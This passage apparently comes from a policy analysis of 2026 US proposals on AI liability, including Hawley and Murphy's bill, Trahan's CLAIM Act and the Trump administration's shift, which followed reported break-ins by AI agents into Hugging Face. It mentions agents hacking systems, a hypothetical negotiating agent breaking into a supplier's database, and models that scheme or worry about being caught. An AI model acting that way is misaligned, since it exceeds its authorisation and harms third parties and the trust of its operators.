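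According to a Chinese-language news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. The federal and state attorneys general could bring cases. The article wrongly presents Hobbhahn's "Minus 12 months" as a forecast for the next 12 months, so its account of the bill may also contain mistakes.

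If the account is right, the bill is stricter with developers than with operators. Suppose a furniture company rents an agent to negotiate with suppliers, and the agent breaks into a supplier's database to see its lowest prices. The developer could be liable even if it didn't know the agent could do this, as long as it should have known. The furniture company would be liable only if it did know. This difference makes sense whether AI is seen as an agent or as an ordinary product, because the developer is more likely to discover a model's tendencies, just as a manufacturer usually knows more about its product than the customer does.

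The developer's duty also depends on what the agent can do, not what it tends to do, so an agent that hacked only on command would meet the same test. Congress could pass the bill without deciding whether AI has dispositions, which may help the bill attract senators who find talk of rogue machines far-fetched.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Third parties would presumably include companies like Hugging Face, which the agents harmed even though it hadn't deployed them. Cantwell released a framework on "catastrophic" risks from AI the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

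Trahan already wanted to impose duties on developers before the break-in. On 4 June, she and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft federal framework, covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from regulating model development. Her October draft added a new way to regulate the same companies.

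| Date in 2026 | Who | Description of AI | Rule or commitment | Older than the break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Cantwell | Software that "goes and attacks systems"; a help to "malign actors" | Regulation of some kind | Unclear |
| 9 September | Blumenthal | Agents that worry about being caught | Compulsory audits of developers | Yes, from 2025 |
| 15 September | Hawley and Blumenthal | "Rogue AI agent swarms" | Federal testing of developers' models | Yes, the same bill |
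| 29 September | White House | A technology companies must develop safely | Voluntary controls and audits | No |
| 30 September to 1 October | Hawley, then with Murphy | "A product" | Civil and criminal liability for developers and operators | In part |
| 7 October | Trahan | Agents that cause harm | Easier lawsuits against developers | No |

The two proposals that describe machines most vividly, in the second and third rows, are for a rule that predates the incident. The newest congressional rules came with plainer language about products and harm. If a change in description had produced the new rules, one would expect them to come with the more vivid language.

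### Hawley and Blumenthal since 2023

Hawley and Blumenthal have worked together on AI since 2023, so their views are better documented over time than those of other lawmakers.

| | 2023 | 2025 | After the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawley's descriptions** | A printing press or an atom bomb; a source of corporate power | A faulty toy car; a system that may scheme | "Rogue AI agent swarms"; "a product" |
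| **Hawley's rules** | A right to sue; licences for developers | A right to sue; compulsory testing | Compulsory testing; civil and criminal liability |
| **Blumenthal's descriptions** | A machine that might act "on its own" | A product; a system that may scheme | Agents that worry about being caught |
| **Blumenthal's rules** | Testing, liability and licences | Testing and liability | Compulsory testing and audits |

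In May 2023 Hawley distrusted the idea of a new agency and preferred lawsuits. Later that year he and Blumenthal proposed that developers register with an independent oversight body, as *Sen. Blumenthal hopes to pass AI legislation by year’s end* reports. So his preferred rules had already changed three years before agents broke into Hugging Face.

In 2025 Senator Hawley's office also announced a bill with Blumenthal that would stop AI companies from training on copyrighted works without permission and let people sue over misused data. The bill treats companies as careless with other people's property and does not depend on whether AI is a tool or an agent. With the AI LEAD Act and the 2026 bill, Hawley has now proposed lawsuits over data misuse, defective chatbots and AI agents that hack.

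The threat of criminal punishment is the newest part of Hawley's 2026 proposal, and Murphy stressed that executives could go to prison. Yet in one respect the bill is less strict than the AI LEAD Act, which would make developers liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect even if they had taken every possible care. The new bill would apply only if developers were reckless or at least failed to take reasonable precautions. After agents did what Hawley had warned about in his 2025 bill on scheming, he proposed a rule based on the developer's fault.

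Blumenthal's position changed even less. He had backed testing since May 2023, and at a September 2025 hearing on chatbots' harm to children, he again called for testing before release, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025). After the break-in, he wanted compulsory audits. He described the machines in more detail because there was more to describe, but he still proposed the same remedy.

Both senators already supported duties on developers before the July break-ins, which weakens the case that the break-ins led them to that position. Their descriptions of AI may still have influenced them earlier. Blumenthal's fear of uncontrolled AI, for example, may have shaped his views in 2023. Studying the break-ins' effect can reveal only so much about lawmakers who already wanted these duties. The most informative subjects would be lawmakers who called AI a tool in June 2026 and opposed new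 duties for its developers.

### A sceptic who moved

President Trump, who can veto what Congress passes, changed his position more than any other sceptic. In March 2026 his administration's legislative framework would have stopped states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct. In mid-September he called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, and two weeks later he praised voluntary commitments.

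By mid-October the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). This brought it closer to Hawley, whom Roll Call had described two weeks earlier as at odds with the White House. If Trump still thought the greater danger was a hoax, his administration had changed its preferred policy without a matching change in how he described AI.

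The reversal may be smaller than it looks, because the March framework protected developers from blame for other people's crimes, and in the Hugging Face case there was no other person to blame. Someone who thinks a company should answer for its own tools but not for its customers' misdeeds could support both positions. Liability after harm also appeals to people who dislike regulators, since it doesn't require companies to get a licence or official approval before releasing a model.

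### What else happened that autumn

Comparing Congress before and after 21 July cannot separate the effects of the break-in from those of other events in those months, most obviously the series of warnings from AI researchers. Blumenthal wrote to Altman 50 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Solender dates several new bipartisan efforts to the week after employees of the leading companies spoke out. That timing fits the warnings better than the break-in. But the break-in could still have prompted these actions, because lawmakers need time to draft bills, and Blumenthal's letter drew on a METR investigation and newspaper reports that appeared only in late August and early September.

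Besides the break-in, OpenAI kept disclosing other incidents, including access to American and Australian government systems. Hawley listed attacks on government agencies at his hearing, so his bill might be a response to the growing number of incidents, or to some of the victims being public bodies.

Lobbying increased at the same time. OpenAI was holding dozens of meetings with members of Congress. On 16 September Senator Bernie Sanders was due to host a private briefing for senators of both parties with the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Senators who attended would have heard new descriptions of AI and arguments for new rules at the same briefing.

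Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation. In July the institute (2026) circulated a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, without requiring victims to prove a defect. Companies that release a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes. In its summary, the group says responsibility "rests with the companies behind it, not the machine". So an organisation that fears uncontrollable AI chose language that rules out blaming the machine, much as supporters of personhood bans do.

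The midterm elections on 3 November gave lawmakers another reason to act. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, reported in September that lawmakers were expressing a broader willingness to regulate AI development. The House was about to leave until after the vote, so members could announce bills with little risk of having to pass them. The elections explain Trahan's behaviour better than the senators', because every House seat was on the ballot. Hawley and Murphy had won new six-year terms in 2024, and Blumenthal's seat was not up until 2028.
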